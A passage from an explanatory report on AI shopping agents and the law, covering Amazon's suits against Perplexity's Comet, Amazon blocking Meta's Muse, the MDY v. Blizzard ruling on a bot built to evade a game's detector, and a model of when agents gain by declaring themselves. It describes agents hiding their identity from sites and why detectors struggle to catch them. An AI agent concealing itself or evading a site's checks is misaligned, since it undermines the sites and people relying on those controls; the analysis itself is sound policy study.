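The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a similar California law. It was also concerned that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and that it said Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

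The ruling therefore does not settle whether an agent must declare itself. It also may not protect an agent that runs in its maker's data centre, because the maker's computers then contact the shop. The traffic that Cloudflare complained about also came from servers, whereas Comet's comes from customers' browsers.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises the brief). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

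On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin says that Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun to block Meta's agent Muse the previous evening. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

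### Glider in court

The same appeals court had already considered a bot maker's liability in *MDY v. Blizzard*. MDY sold Glider, the World of Warcraft bot that Gianvecchio and colleagues studied. Blizzard is often described as having sued MDY, but MDY went to court first, in 2006, to ask for a ruling that Glider was legal. Blizzard then brought its own claims. In December 2010 the Ninth Circuit decided three points:

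- Copyright: players who used Glider broke their agreement with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, because the ban on bots had nothing to do with copying the game. MDY was therefore not liable for helping them infringe.
- Circumvention: MDY did break the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans the sale of tools for getting past certain access controls. Blizzard's scanner, Warden, controlled access to the live game world, and MDY had sold Glider as a way to avoid it.
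- Interference with contracts: a trial would have to decide whether MDY had unlawfully interfered with Blizzard's agreements with its players.

In both cases, the court refused to treat breaking a rule against automation as a violation of a much more powerful law. Blizzard's successful claim depended on having a detector that MDY had set out to evade. A shop that only states a rule against agents would find it harder to make such a claim, and an ordinary product page may not be protected as the game world was.

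The third point is closer to Amazon's position. A company that knows a shop's terms and helps customers break them might be liable for interference, even if the customers access the site themselves. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, points to Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. Ticketmaster won even though, as Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves. He thinks courts may end up examining how much a company continues to do for its users after supplying the software. The outcome would then depend on each product's design, making cases expensive to litigate and hard for a small developer to predict.

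### Whether declaring pays

Even a clear legal duty to declare would have little effect on an operator whom nobody could catch. The incentive can be written as a simple comparison. Let s be the chance that a site serves a declared agent and d the chance that it catches an undeclared one. Let V be the value of a completed task, and C any cost of being caught beyond losing the task. Declaring is worthwhile when sV > (1 − d)V − dC, or

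s > 1 − d(1 + C/V).

If the site catches no undeclared agents (d = 0), operators gain nothing by declaring theirs, however severe the penalty. If it catches 20% of undeclared agents and only stops their tasks, it has to serve more than 80% of declared agents to make declaring worthwhile. If a caught operator also loses the value of two completed tasks, for example through a suspended account, that threshold falls to 40%.

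Current incentives mostly discourage agents from identifying themselves. Amazon refuses Comet and Muse, so s is zero for those agents. Tests by Wang and colleagues also suggest that developers have little reason to declare their agents. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only Manus, the one agent that had probably identified itself.

A site might also admit declared agents but treat them worse, and their users could end up paying more for the same product. In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a discussion among web engineers, one participant said that publishers had good reason to give people with agents a bad experience, and asked why a site would not charge agents a different price. Another expected large companies to avoid this for fear of bad publicity, but thought small shops might try it.

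Sites can encourage agents to identify themselves by giving declared agents something useful, such as faster pages, fewer CAPTCHAs or a reliable checkout. They can also penalize agents that hide. Lichess does both. It gives labelled bots an official interface and rated games, and it closes or marks the accounts of players who secretly use a chess program. Penalizing hidden agents requires a detector. Amazon also needed one to block Muse, which by Amazon's account had not identified itself.

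Signed traffic can help build that detector, because every signed session is a labelled example of an agent. But these examples have the same weakness as those from the official bot in Yul-Hyul-Gang-Ho Online.

When some agents identify themselves, detecting the rest also becomes harder. In the earlier example of 100 agents among 30,000 visitors, the detector had a precision of 23%. If 80 of the agents sign their requests, only 20 are left to detect. The detector flags 18 of them and the same 299 people, so its precision falls to just under 6%.

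At that precision, the shop in the previous section could still justify a two-second delay for everyone flagged, but nothing close to a block. A two-second delay hardly matters to an agent that takes three minutes to buy something, so it gives the 20 undeclared agents almost no reason to start signing. To justify a stronger penalty, the shop would need a detector with a much lower false positive rate, or a second check that honest customers can easily pass.
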